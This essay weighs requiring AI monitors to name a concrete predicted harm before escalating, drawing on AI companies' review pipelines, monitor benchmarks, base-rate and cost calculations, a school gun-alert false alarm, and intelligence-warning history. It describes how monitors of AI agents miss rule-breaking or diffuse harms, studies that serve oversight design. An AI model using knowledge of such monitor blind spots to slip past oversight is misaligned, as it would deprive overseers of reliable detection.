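# Requiring AI monitors to name a concrete predicted harm before escalating

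## What the rule would require of a monitor

An AI monitor is a system that checks records of behaviour for signs of danger. The records may be a person's conversations with a chatbot, the frames of a security camera, or the transcript of an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and its transcript contains its instructions, its actions and what it wrote. Companies use monitors because there are far too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitors that have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that Claude, the company's AI model, reads and writes.

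A flag is a monitor's mark that something looks wrong. Escalation means passing the flagged matter to someone with more authority, such as a human reviewer, a manager or the police. Danger is rare in most of these records, so even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms (escalations where there was no danger), and the people who check them run short of time. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are real dangers that nobody escalates.

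The named-harm rule would require a monitor to state a concrete predicted harm before escalating. Under the rule, a monitor could escalate a prediction that a user means to set fire to a particular shop on Friday night, but not a judgment that a conversation is disturbing. The argument for the rule is that a vague worry is easy to produce and gives a reviewer nothing to check. The argument against it is that some dangers are slow or new, and for a long time nobody can say what they will lead to.

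No AI developer, regulator or researcher appears to have proposed the rule in this form for AI monitors. But parts of it are in the instructions developers write for monitors and in their review teams' procedures, and other professions have used versions of it for years.

### From flag to outside authority

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical review process for ChatGPT. Automated systems scan conversations and flag some of them. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and then dismiss it, act against the account or send it on for closer review. A limited subset goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI reports some of those cases to the police. Anthropic's investigators follow a similar sequence of detection, investigation and account bans, and Anthropic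 shares its findings with governments where relevant.

Some companies run a second automated review before any person looks. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool does this when checking the output of its AI tools, which millions of teachers use. A language model judges a response against written criteria up to five times, and only a response that fails every time enters the main queue for analysts. The system records a split verdict at a lower priority.

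The rule could apply at any of these steps, and its effect would vary considerably between them. If it applied to the monitor, it would determine what people ever see. A monitor often has only a single session to judge from, and any concern it could not state as a specific harm would be dropped before anyone could add context. If the rule applied at the second review, the first monitor could flag freely and another model would try to identify the harm. A human reviewer has still more information, such as the account's history. At the last step the rule is close to common sense, since police officers need to know whom to look for and where.

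Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution about the first step. Its usual monitor is a classifier, a model trained on a fixed list of harms to sort each interaction into harmful or harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company added a less rigid method when it let Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be ordinary software testing or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a monitor can't tell which from a single click. The added method summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries, usually for one user at a time, to reveal patterns across hundreds of interactions. The second summary sorts the usage into tiers of harm and cites particular interactions, which a human reviewer reads alongside a random sample of the rest.

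The monitor works from a list of harms, but it also has instructions to flag plainly harmful use that the list does not cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. This counts against fixed lists more than against the named-harm rule, which only requires the monitor to state a harm when it escalates, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A monitor that sees someone buying ingredients for explosives can easily state the harm. The click farm is a harder case because a single click gives the monitor no harm to state.

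### Evidence, policy and harm

The rule would require a monitor to state the harm it predicts, which is easy to confuse with stating the evidence it saw or the policy that someone broke. Suppose an agent tidying a company's code copies a file of passwords into a public folder. The evidence is the copy command, at a particular line of the transcript. The policy is the company's instruction never to move passwords. The harm might be that an outsider finds the file, logs in to the payroll system within days and diverts salaries. If the passwords had expired a year ago, the monitor could be right about the evidence and the policy but wrong about the harm. An action could also be dangerous without breaking any written policy.

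Existing monitors mostly have to cite evidence and the policy at issue. In the experiments of *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a language model watches an agent that must keep a value secret while it chats with another agent. The monitor has to score from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the agent is breaking its operator's rule, and give an explanation that refers to specific parts of the history. In a second version, the monitor predicts whether the agent will break the rule. Neither version requires the monitor to say who would suffer from the breach.

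Each of Anthropic's classifiers looks for a specific type of policy violation. OpenAI penalizes users for breaching the law, its terms or its policies, and may tell them its reasons, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. When the concern is violence, OpenAI's reviewers also consider whether the user may go on to commit it, which is a separate judgement from whether the conversation broke a policy.

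In the one direct test among these sources, having to justify a flag appeared to make monitors less careful. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 language models 3,010 samples of AI behaviour, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless counterparts on matched tasks. In one condition, the models only had to say whether there was misbehaviour. In the other, they also had to quote concrete evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. On explicit violations, such as insecure code or compliance with a harmful request, requiring evidence led to fewer misses but sharply more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement encourages over-interpretation when there is alarming text to quote.

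The same requirement helped little when a misleading hint in the question had skewed the answer. The monitors still missed most of the distortion, probably because it spreads through the reasoning and no single passage shows it. The experiment did not test requiring a prediction of harm, which might work differently. But language models can easily write plausible stories, so a monitor that must name a harm may make one up.

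How much that matters depends on how much the prediction has to contain. A full one has five parts:

- who will act
- how they will do it
- against whom or what
- by when
- what an observer would see next if the prediction is right

The signs in the last part let a reviewer check the prediction before the harm occurs. Intelligence analysts keep lists of such signs and call them indicators. Few real warnings include all five parts. OpenAI's criteria for calling the police, for instance, allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time.

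Each added part also makes the whole prediction less likely to be true. If each of the five parts has a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole prediction has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). The danger may be much more likely than that, because the same person could act next week or choose another target. A workable rule would therefore treat the stated harm as the most likely of several, and would allow a warning even if that exact version of events is improbable.

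### The base-rate calculation

The main argument for the rule is arithmetical. The base rate is the share of cases the monitor reads that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the named-harm rule lowers both its recall and its false alarm rate. The numbers in this table are invented.

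| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| True flags per day | 9 | 6 |
| False flags per day | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are true | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 84 |
| Dangerous sessions missed per day | 1 | 4 |

A false alarm rate of 1% across nearly a million harmless sessions produces nearly 10,000 false alarms. The rule cuts reviewers' work to a twentieth and makes each flag about thirteen times as likely to be real. However, the monitor also misses three more harmful sessions a day.

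The rule's effect depends heavily on which 4 of the 10 dangerous sessions the monitor now misses. If the misses are random, someone who returns day after day will probably be flagged before long. But the rule filters by whether a harm is easy to state, so the missed sessions could all be of one kind, such as diffuse harm, which builds up from many small acts, none of them serious or conclusive alone. The monitor would then miss that kind every day, and its recall for that kind would be zero even though its overall recall was 60%.

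Published figures often look better than the invented ones because the test sets contain a high share of dangerous cases. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that go beyond their instructions, reports a recall of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6% for its best monitor. Misbehaving agents made up 8.1% of the test set, and at that base rate about 60% of the alerts are true. On the million sessions above, the same monitor would raise about 56,000 false flags a day and 9 or 10 true ones.

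The best evidence from a working system comes from MagicSchool. Over six months its evaluators ran 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model could not confirm. Rohlfs and colleagues then tightened the criteria. Some evaluators now had to pass a response if the violation was a judgement call, and others if the fault was confined to one place and did not dominate the response. The company also repeated the judging, as described above, and chose a suitable model for each evaluator. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while true flags rose from 24 to 43. Recall on that benchmark therefore improved when stricter criteria were combined with better judging.

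That result is encouraging for the rule, with one large reservation. To check that severe failures still set off a flag, the team used 570 synthetic cases, all unambiguous violations, and dropped borderline ones. The evaluators caught every case. But the test doesn't show whether they would catch serious failures that are hard to recognise, which are the ones critics of a named-harm rule worry about. MagicSchool was also screening for known faults in its own product, so it could describe each fault beforehand.

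### The cost test

Whether three extra misses are too many depends on what a miss costs and what a review costs. A simple test is to escalate when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss that escalation would prevent, exceeds the cost of escalating. In symbols, with *p* for the probability, *L* for the preventable loss and *C* for the cost, the condition is

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equally *p* > *C* / *L*.

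If a human review costs $50 and would prevent a loss of $1 million, the threshold is 50 / 1,000,000, or 0.005%. In the example above, a session picked at random has a 0.001% chance of being dangerous, so a flagged session needs to be only five times as likely to be dangerous to be worth reviewing. A monitor can find such sessions without predicting a specific harm.

On these figures, the rule loses money. It cuts the daily cost of review from about $500,000, for some 10,000 flags, to about $25,000, but it also cuts the losses prevented from $9 million to $6 million. The extra reviews done without the rule cost roughly $158,000 for each additional danger found, well below the $1 million loss prevented.

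This calculation assumes there are enough reviewers to check every flag. If the company can manage only 500 reviews a day and draws them at random from the flags, reviewers would find about one dangerous session every two days without the rule, and nearly all 6 every day with it. On these figures, the rule is the better choice if reviewers' time has a hard limit, and paying for more reviewers is better if it doesn't. Rohlfs and colleagues call analyst attention "the binding operational resource" in their system. The company could also put flags with a stated harm at the front of the queue and keep the others behind them, which is close to what MagicSchool does with split verdicts.

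Suppose a police call costs $50,000 (another invented figure), including the officers' time and the harm to a wrongly suspected person. The threshold for the same $1 million loss is then 5%. A flag has about a 0.09% chance of being true if the monitor doesn't follow the rule and about 1.2% if it does, so neither flag should go straight to the police. Someone first has to find evidence that raises the probability, and details such as a target or a date help because they can be checked. A police call therefore needs much more specificity than a cheap review, which needs little.

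A weakness of the test is that its figure for the loss, *L*, comes from the harm the monitor names. If the monitor cannot name a harm, it has no value to enter for *L*. Naming a catastrophe makes *L* so large that the session qualifies for review almost regardless of probability. At a loss of $1 billion, the threshold for a $50 review falls below the base rate in the example, so all of the million sessions qualify.

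### The Baltimore County alert

Naming a concrete harm wrongly can provoke a forceful response, as a false alarm at an American school shows. On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans security cameras for guns sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps after football practice. Police officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him but found no weapon, as BBC News reported in *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*.

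The chain of review was sensible on paper. Omnilert, the company that makes the system, told BBC News that its reviewers had verified the image before passing it to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained district safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts should go to the police. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., and the staff cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported it to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police station. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

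Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings the following month. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the image, but missed the message cancelling the alert. The system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near the hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 had required a call to the police.

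The alert did fairly well against the five parts of a full prediction, since it identified a particular person with a particular weapon, at a known place, at that moment. Most versions of the named-harm rule would have allowed it. Four students have since sued the district, the police and Omnilert, as their lawyers announced in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). Their complaint alleges that the system classified the crisp packet as a gun with a 90% confidence score, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has tested the claim. If it is right, the score did not indicate the probability of a real gun, because so few of the district's alerts had ever needed the police.

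A school shooting is so great a loss that even a very small chance of one justifies looking at the picture, and the safety staff did so within two minutes. The mistake was sending armed officers when this less drastic check was available and had already come back negative. People cleared the student by examining the image, but the patrol officers received only a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, the principal's message to the school's officer reportedly called the object "maybe not" a gun, but the report the patrol officers were answering left out that doubt. A rule that required a monitor to name a harm, but not to include the evidence for it, would have changed nothing that evening.

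A monitor that looks for a narrow, concrete target can still miss it. In January 2025, a student shot a classmate dead at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the same Omnilert product was in use. It raised no alarm over the gun. School officials said the student had been too far from the cameras, Amanda Musa of CNN reported, and Omnilert's chief executive said the weapon had not been visible.

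## How intelligence analysts use indicators and name events

Military intelligence agencies have worked on a version of the monitor's problem since the late 1940s. Their analysts receive far more reports than they can follow up. Hardly any concern a real attack, but missing one that does can be disastrous. The analysts' main tool is a list of indicators. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government for three decades, explained how to make and use one in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), abridged from a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

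The practice Grabo describes is looser than a strict named-harm rule. Analysts have to say what kind of danger they expect when they warn a policymaker, but they don't have to predict an attack with a place and a date. They don't have to name a danger at all when they decide which reports to keep, discuss with colleagues or investigate.

### Making and using a list

To draw up a list of indicators, an analyst first imagines how a particular country would prepare for war. Some preparations can be deduced, because any army has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order to attack. The analyst infers the rest from the country's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. US analysts refined their lists for the Soviet Union after watching it prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

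The next step is to work out what an outsider might see. "Mobilisation" is too broad to look for, so a list may split it into a dozen or more separate actions. Here is a short list for an invasion, drawn mostly from questions in Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987):

- Is the country calling up reservists?
- Have army units left their home bases for assembly areas or forward positions?
- Are fuel and ammunition moving towards the border?
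- Is the army requisitioning civilian lorries?
- Has the government imposed unusual military security?
- Have its leaders cancelled foreign trips, or has its propaganda become more hostile?

All of these indicators can have innocent explanations. Armies hold exercises, and leaders cancel trips when they are ill. Even before a real war, a country takes only a fraction of the steps on a full list, and spies and satellites detect only some of those. An analyst who waited to see most of the listed steps would therefore never issue a warning.

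Analysts then collect reports, and Grabo recommends entering every relevant one in a chronology under the date when the event happened, which may be weeks before the report arrived. The analyst also enters rumours and oddities that match nothing on the list, without having to prove that they are connected. Many anomalies lead nowhere, but Grabo includes them because "all crises are made up of anomalies".

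After that, the analyst weighs each item against several explanations, such as preparation for war, a show of force or nothing important. The analyst judges whether there is a threat of military action, and tells a policymaker, only after this weighing. Grabo says that, in her experience, ticking off items on a list without weighing them has never produced a warning and never will.

One way to weigh evidence is Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising probabilities when new information arrives. Grabo gives an example in which analysts start with a 20% chance that one country will attack another in force, a 30% chance of a limited attack and a 50% chance of no attack. Suppose they then learn that the first country is calling up reservists. They think this would happen 80% of the time before a full attack, 50% of the time before a limited one and 10% of the time otherwise. (These three figures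 are invented.) Multiplying each starting chance by the matching figure gives 0.16, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.36. Dividing each by that total gives the new chances:

| | Before the call-up | After the call-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in force | 20% | 44% |
| Limited attack | 30% | 42% |
| No attack | 50% | 14% |

The chance of some kind of attack has risen from 50% to 86%, but neither kind is more likely than not. A rule requiring the analyst to say which attack was probable would block a warning that is very likely to be right, while a rule that accepted "an attack on the neighbour" would allow the warning.

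Grabo doubts that the arithmetic adds much, because analysts disagree about the figures and someone who dislikes the result can adjust them until it looks right. She values the method because it makes people examine every item and reveals where they disagree. She cites a later study that applied it to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In mid-September the odds were more than three to one against the Soviet Union putting strategic missiles in Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, a week before the United States found the missiles, the odds were even. A reader who saw only the final figure would have learned little, but the rapid rise in the estimated probability was a good reason to look harder at Cuba.

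### Probability, intention and timing

Grabo criticizes officials who want proof, because nobody can prove in advance what another government will decide, so a warning is always an assessment of probabilities. She is equally critical of analysts who list worrying facts, or say that an enemy "could" attack, without saying what they believe. By her standard, analysts who issue a warning should say what the other side is probably preparing to do. That is a version of the named-harm rule, though it applies to the last step, issuing the warning, and allows considerable doubt.

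Grabo thinks analysts can judge what an enemy intends as well as what it can do, contrary to an old military maxim that they should judge only capability. She agrees that capability comes first, since a commander has to prepare for whatever the other army is able to do. But a military build-up is often the best single sign of intent, because governments seldom pay for a huge one that they don't expect to use.

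The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia shows the danger of waiting for more specific evidence. Some of the Soviet units that took part had moved to the border in early May. By about 1 August, US intelligence had concluded that the invasion force was ready. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then reached a shaky political agreement, and analysts put less stress on the danger, although the force was still growing. They reported that the Soviet Union could invade but put off judging whether it would, seemingly because they hoped for clearer evidence. Soviet troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August. When Grabo later asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had called an invasion probable, he said people had been afraid of being wrong.

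Many of the people most surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia then overcorrected and feared that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border. Careful use of the indicators would have supported issuing a warning about Czechoslovakia and withholding one about Romania. In these two cases, the indicators could have reduced both misses and false alarms without anyone predicting a date.

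Grabo trusts timing less than any other part of a prediction. In *Strategic Warning*, she reports a study of 162 military operations with a planned attack date. About 44% started late, 5% started early and 51% kept to the plan. Even an analyst who knew the planned date would have been wrong about half the time.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them, starting with 12 November 1939. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the attack that came on 10 May 1940, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. The warning was specific and the source was excellent, but so many earlier dates had passed without an attack that people had lost faith in both.

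Specific reports can also be false. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US intelligence received about one report a month giving a date for the attack. Another predicted an attack in June, and analysts gave it no more weight than the rest. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet agents planted many of these reports. A rule that let through any report with a named harm and a date would have passed all these false alarms.

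Vaguer timing creates a different problem, because a warning with no end date is hard to sustain. In October 1969, US analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers were tired of hearing about an attack that hadn't come. They renewed it in January, and the offensive began in mid-February. The analysts had been right throughout about who would attack and roughly where.

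Nearly all of Grabo's examples are attacks that happened or crises that came close to one. She does not count the build-ups that came to nothing, so her evidence is good on missed attacks but weaker on false alarms. Her view that several false alerts are better than one missed attack also comes from military cases, where the losses are enormous, and does not necessarily apply to a monitor that reads a million conversations a day.

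### A growing danger and a particular attack

Intelligence analysts distinguish two kinds of warning, which differ in how much they must predict. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who wrote widely on analysis, described tactical warning as the search for a specific incident, including who will strike, at what target, when and how. An example would be "this group will bomb that embassy on Friday." In strategic warning, analysts tell policymakers that a threat has changed in level or character, so that policymakers can reconsider how well prepared they are. They might warn that the group now has the means and the will to bomb embassies.

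Grabo distinguishes the two by time. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving or can't be called back, and strategic warning comes early enough to act on. The two definitions often classify a warning the same way, because the details of an attack tend to become clear late, if at all. An attacker can hide the final order, which takes hours, far more easily than the weeks of troop movements before it. Grabo found that evidence often thins out just before an attack, because the visible preparations are over.

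James Wirtz, a political scientist who studies intelligence, draws a similar distinction between two methods. In indications and warning, analysts use lists of indicators to tell officials when an opponent has changed its posture in a way that makes dangerous action more likely. In "specific event prediction", they say who will do what, where, how, when and why, early enough for officials to stop it. A strict named-harm rule would require a similar five-part prediction. Wirtz says that policymakers and the public have come to expect specific event prediction, and that the older method has fallen out of fashion as a result. Analysts rarely make such predictions successfully, though US naval intelligence did before the Japanese attack on Midway in 1942.

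The assumption that warning means predicting an event describes what customers want better than what the method can deliver. An article on the COVID-19 pandemic in Responsible Statecraft (2020) likewise argues, under the heading "Warning is not prediction", that warners can usually describe risks but not foretell specific events. Proctor (2024), reviewing the literature and practitioners' views, concludes that warning needs a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities".

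Proctor's phrase is closer to Grabo's insistence on probabilities than it sounds. Grabo also wants analysts to watch for remote possibilities, and she points out that a warning's importance depends on what might happen as well as on the odds. An even chance that a country will finish a road to its border is a minor matter, but an even chance that it will attack is a crisis, as is a far smaller chance of a nuclear attack. The cost test gives the same result. But almost anything is possible, so an analyst who reports every possibility tells the reader nothing.

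### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

In 1990 Charles Allen was the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, responsible for alerting the government to coming crises. Few of his colleagues expected Iraq to start a war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait because it wanted to protect its "image of moderation". CIA analysts repeatedly called a war unlikely in the near term. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran and rarely questioned that assumption.

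The US military command for the Middle East was a little more wary. On 24 April it made Iraq a formal warning problem, at a level that means "potential threat". The command could take this step without predicting an invasion of Kuwait. The step committed analysts to watching Iraq more closely, a low-effort response to a vague concern.

In July, Iraq accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil and began moving troops to the border. On 25 July, Allen issued a "warning of war". He judged that Iraq had nearly enough forces in place to occupy much of Kuwait in a corps-sized operation, with tens of thousands of soldiers. He put the chance of some kind of military operation at better than 60%, which is just enough to count as "probable" on the scale of words and percentages that Grabo reproduces. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack". Iraqi troops invaded that evening, Washington time,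 early on 2 August in Kuwait.

The first warning changed little. Arab leaders, including President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, were assuring Washington that Saddam Hussein would not invade, and many officials thought he was using the troops to frighten Kuwait into concessions. The United States held a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates, and on 28 July President George H. W. Bush sent Saddam a conciliatory message. The second warning came only hours before the invasion.

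Allen's first warning identified the attacker, the target and the rough size of the operation, but not the date. Most named-harm rules would have allowed it, but a rule that also required a date would have delayed it by a week, until it was almost useless. The command's step in April would have failed even a lenient rule, since "potential threat" is not a predicted harm.

Nobody can know whether a blunt threat from Washington in the last week of July would have stopped the invasion. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that the outcomes of warnings lie on a spectrum from complete failure to full success, and Allen's seems to belong somewhere in the middle. He was right eight days before the invasion, but he did not persuade the people who could act. His 60% estimate also left up to a 40% chance of no operation at all, which was enough to justify a stern message or a few more ships, but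 probably not going to war.

### The case for precision

The best evidence for demanding precise warnings comes from Erik Dahl, a retired naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School. Most studies of surprise attack examine failures, which makes it hard to tell what would have helped. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared failures with attacks that defenders foiled. He compared Pearl Harbor with Midway. He also compared the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a foiled 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks. He then tested his explanation on other military surprises and a larger set of failed terrorist plots.

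The warning at Midway was precise. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They suspected this was Midway Atoll, so they had the garrison there send an uncoded message saying that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed the codebreakers and had his aircraft carriers waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived. In the New York case, an informant inside the group recorded the plotters for the FBI, and agents arrested several of them while they were mixing explosives.

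Dahl found that successful prevention required both precise, tactical warning and leaders who were receptive to it. Broad strategic warnings were also common before the failures, but leaders seldom acted on them. The months before September 2001 fit this pattern. US agencies issued several threat reports, including the President's Daily Brief headed "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US", but HSToday points out that none of them referred to the actual plot. Dahl's later *Warnings Unheeded, Again* compares the failure to contain COVID-19 to Pearl Harbor and, above all, to 11 September.

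Grabo also uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue for precision. In September 1962, a US intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Critics have called the estimate a failure, but Grabo doubts that a correct one would have changed much. President Kennedy needed evidence that missiles were in Cuba or on their way before he could confront Moscow, and his analysts' judgment that they were likely would not have been enough.

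Dahl's finding persuasively explains what makes leaders act. It gives weaker support to a rule that blocks imprecise warnings, because the cases with precise warnings may have been the easier ones. The navy had broken Japanese codes, and the FBI had a man among the plotters. Such access gives defenders the details of an attack and also makes it easier to stop. Careless plotters also leave more evidence and are easier to catch. Requiring detail from analysts without such access would not give them that access.

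Receptive leaders may also help produce precise warnings. The FBI dropped its informant in 1992 and took him back after the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993, when it had every reason to listen. It got the detailed warning that stopped the second plot only after taking him back, so it believed in a general danger before it had the specifics. Grabo describes disbelief having the opposite effect in Korea in 1950, where US agencies collected too little intelligence on the North mainly because they didn't believe it would attack.

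Because the comparison covers only attacks that succeeded or failed, it also leaves out precise warnings of attacks that nobody was planning, like the monthly dates for a North Korean invasion, so it cannot give a false alarm rate for precise warnings. Oster's warnings to the Dutch show that precise warnings achieve nothing when the listener has stopped believing them, which supports Dahl's point that precision and a receptive listener both matter.

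A general warning can justify a search, and the search may produce the specific warning needed to justify a major response. Requiring specifics before the search would remove one of the main ways of getting them.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

An indicator list can contain only the preparations that someone has thought of, for a danger that someone has imagined. Grabo accepts this. Every crisis produces developments that were not on any list, and some of them never happen again. In *Warning and Crisis Management*, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning looks back on a career full of crises and says the only thing that characterised them was that "they were all different".

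Experts are not always the best people to fill the gaps, because their knowledge of the past can make a new event harder to name. In the mid-1950s, a senior US analyst of Soviet politics spent weeks resisting the conclusion that Moscow was about to sell arms to the Middle East. The evidence was almost overwhelming, but the Soviet Union had never exported arms outside the communist world, so the analyst thought it never would. China specialists were among the most reluctant to believe that China would enter the Korean War.

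Analysts can also name the wrong event. In the summer of 1961, thousands of East Germans were fleeing to the West through Berlin. US analysts expected the communist authorities to respond by cutting off Berlin from the rest of East Germany, and the evidence supported them. On 13 August the authorities instead closed the border between East and West Berlin, where they later built the wall. The analysts had the right actor and motive, but an observer looking for the event they named would have watched the wrong border. Among the surprise attacks in the study that Grabo draws on, the defender was wrong about the place in 72% of cases, the time in 66% and the attacker's strength in 57%.

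The months before the Cuban missile crisis are the hardest case for a named-harm rule. By the spring of 1962, some analysts felt that the Soviet Union was up to something, but they had no tangible sign that it involved Cuba. One group studied the Soviet Union and Berlin, another studied Latin America, and the two worked largely apart. Analysts saw only afterwards that Moscow's apparent confidence about settling the Berlin question that year might have been connected with the missiles. None of them could have named the harm in the spring, but if they had shared their unease, the two groups might have compared what they knew sooner.

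Grabo admits that such early, speculative reports are often wrong and that policymakers tend to ask for proof. She still thinks they are worth writing, even if they never leave the intelligence agencies, because they can prompt new collection and uncover forgotten information. She adds that officials are most receptive when they can respond with a small step, such as a diplomatic inquiry, and are much less willing to move troops on a hunch.

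Intelligence agencies have tried to widen the range of dangers they can imagine. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) offers analysts frameworks for doing so. *Rethinking Warning* (Gressang and Wirtz, 2021) describes "red team" exercises in which Daniel Gressang, who spent 31 years at the National Security Agency, and others invented specific future threats and worked out what events would show that each was developing. Other federal agencies then used the resulting lists for warning and for planning their response. Designers of an AI monitor could use the same method to list new kinds of harm before they happen, though the list would still omit any harm that no one in the exercise thought of.

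For years, scientists and intelligence agencies had accurately warned that a pandemic was increasingly likely. Gressang and Wirtz call these warnings "diffuse" because they described a growing risk rather than a particular outbreak. They also suggest that the warnings may have misled people by focusing on the disease and neglecting the disruption caused by illness and by the response to it. The named-harm rule could create a similar problem even when warnings are specific, because a warner who must name one harm may pick the obvious one, and readers may then prepare for little else.

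More specific warning of COVID-19 would have had to come mainly from medical surveillance, according to HSToday. But many countries were doing little testing, and Chinese officials blocked reports of the disease during the first weeks of the outbreak. A government that refused to prepare until it could name the virus and the city would have missed years in which it could have bought masks and ventilators. However, a general warning that stays true for decades does not justify closing schools in any particular week.

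### The duty to warn

US intelligence agencies have one formal rule that depends on a specific harm. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, an agency that acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The target can be a person, a group or a place, and the victim need not be American. Exceptions include cases where the victim already knows of the threat or where a warning would endanger an intelligence source. If no exception applies and it is unclear whether the information meets the threshold, the agency should lean towards warning.

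The directive covers only deliberate violence, so it would not have applied to the early warnings of COVID-19, however detailed. It obliges the agency to warn someone outside it when a threat is specific, but unlike a named-harm rule, it does not stop an analyst from taking a vaguer worry to a superior. The high threshold applies only to the outside warning, which can expose a source or frighten a stranger.

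Even a warning that meets this threshold can have the wrong date. On 7 March 2024, the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. US officials later said they had also passed information to the Russian government under the duty-to-warn policy. President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. On 22 March, nearly two weeks after the 48 hours ended, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue on the edge of Moscow.

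## The US public terror alert and its demand for specific threats

The duty to warn applies when an agency knows whom an attacker means to harm. For threats to the country at large, the US government has had two public alert systems since 2002. Under the first, officials could raise the alert level on a general sense that an attack had become more likely. The second, which replaced it in 2011, reserved alerts for credible threats. The government then issued no alerts for more than four and a half years. The change is a rough before-and-after test of a named-harm rule, although the terrorists and their methods also changed over the same period.

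### The colour-coded scale

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials warned the public often and inconsistently. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) describes an FBI warning that put 18,000 police agencies on high alert for over two months. Gordon Johndroe, a former White House homeland security official, told Grossman that people had no baseline, so they couldn't tell whether the threat was greater this week than last.

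The Homeland Security Advisory System, which the White House introduced in March 2002, was meant to supply that baseline. It rated the risk of a terrorist attack by colour: green for low, blue for general, yellow for significant, orange for high and red for severe. Federal agencies had to take protective measures at each level. At yellow they watched critical sites more closely, at orange they restricted access to buildings, and at red they could close them. The alert level started at yellow and had never dropped below it by January 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*.

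Officials choosing a level considered how credible the information was, whether other sources supported it, how specific and imminent the threat was, and how bad an attack would be. Specificity was only one factor, so they could raise the level without it. They did so eight times in under five years, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* gives the dates:

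| Raised | Lowered | Coverage | Reason given to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Sept 2002 | 24 Sept 2002 | Whole country | A senior al-Qaeda operative had spoken of attacks timed for the 11 September anniversary |
| 7 Feb 2003 | 27 Feb 2003 | Whole country | Al-Qaeda leaders had stressed attacks on flats, hotels and other lightly guarded targets |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | Al-Qaeda would probably respond to a war in Iraq |
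| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and reports of possible attacks in the US |
| 21 Dec 2003 | 9 Jan 2004 | Whole country | Many more reports of threats around the holidays |
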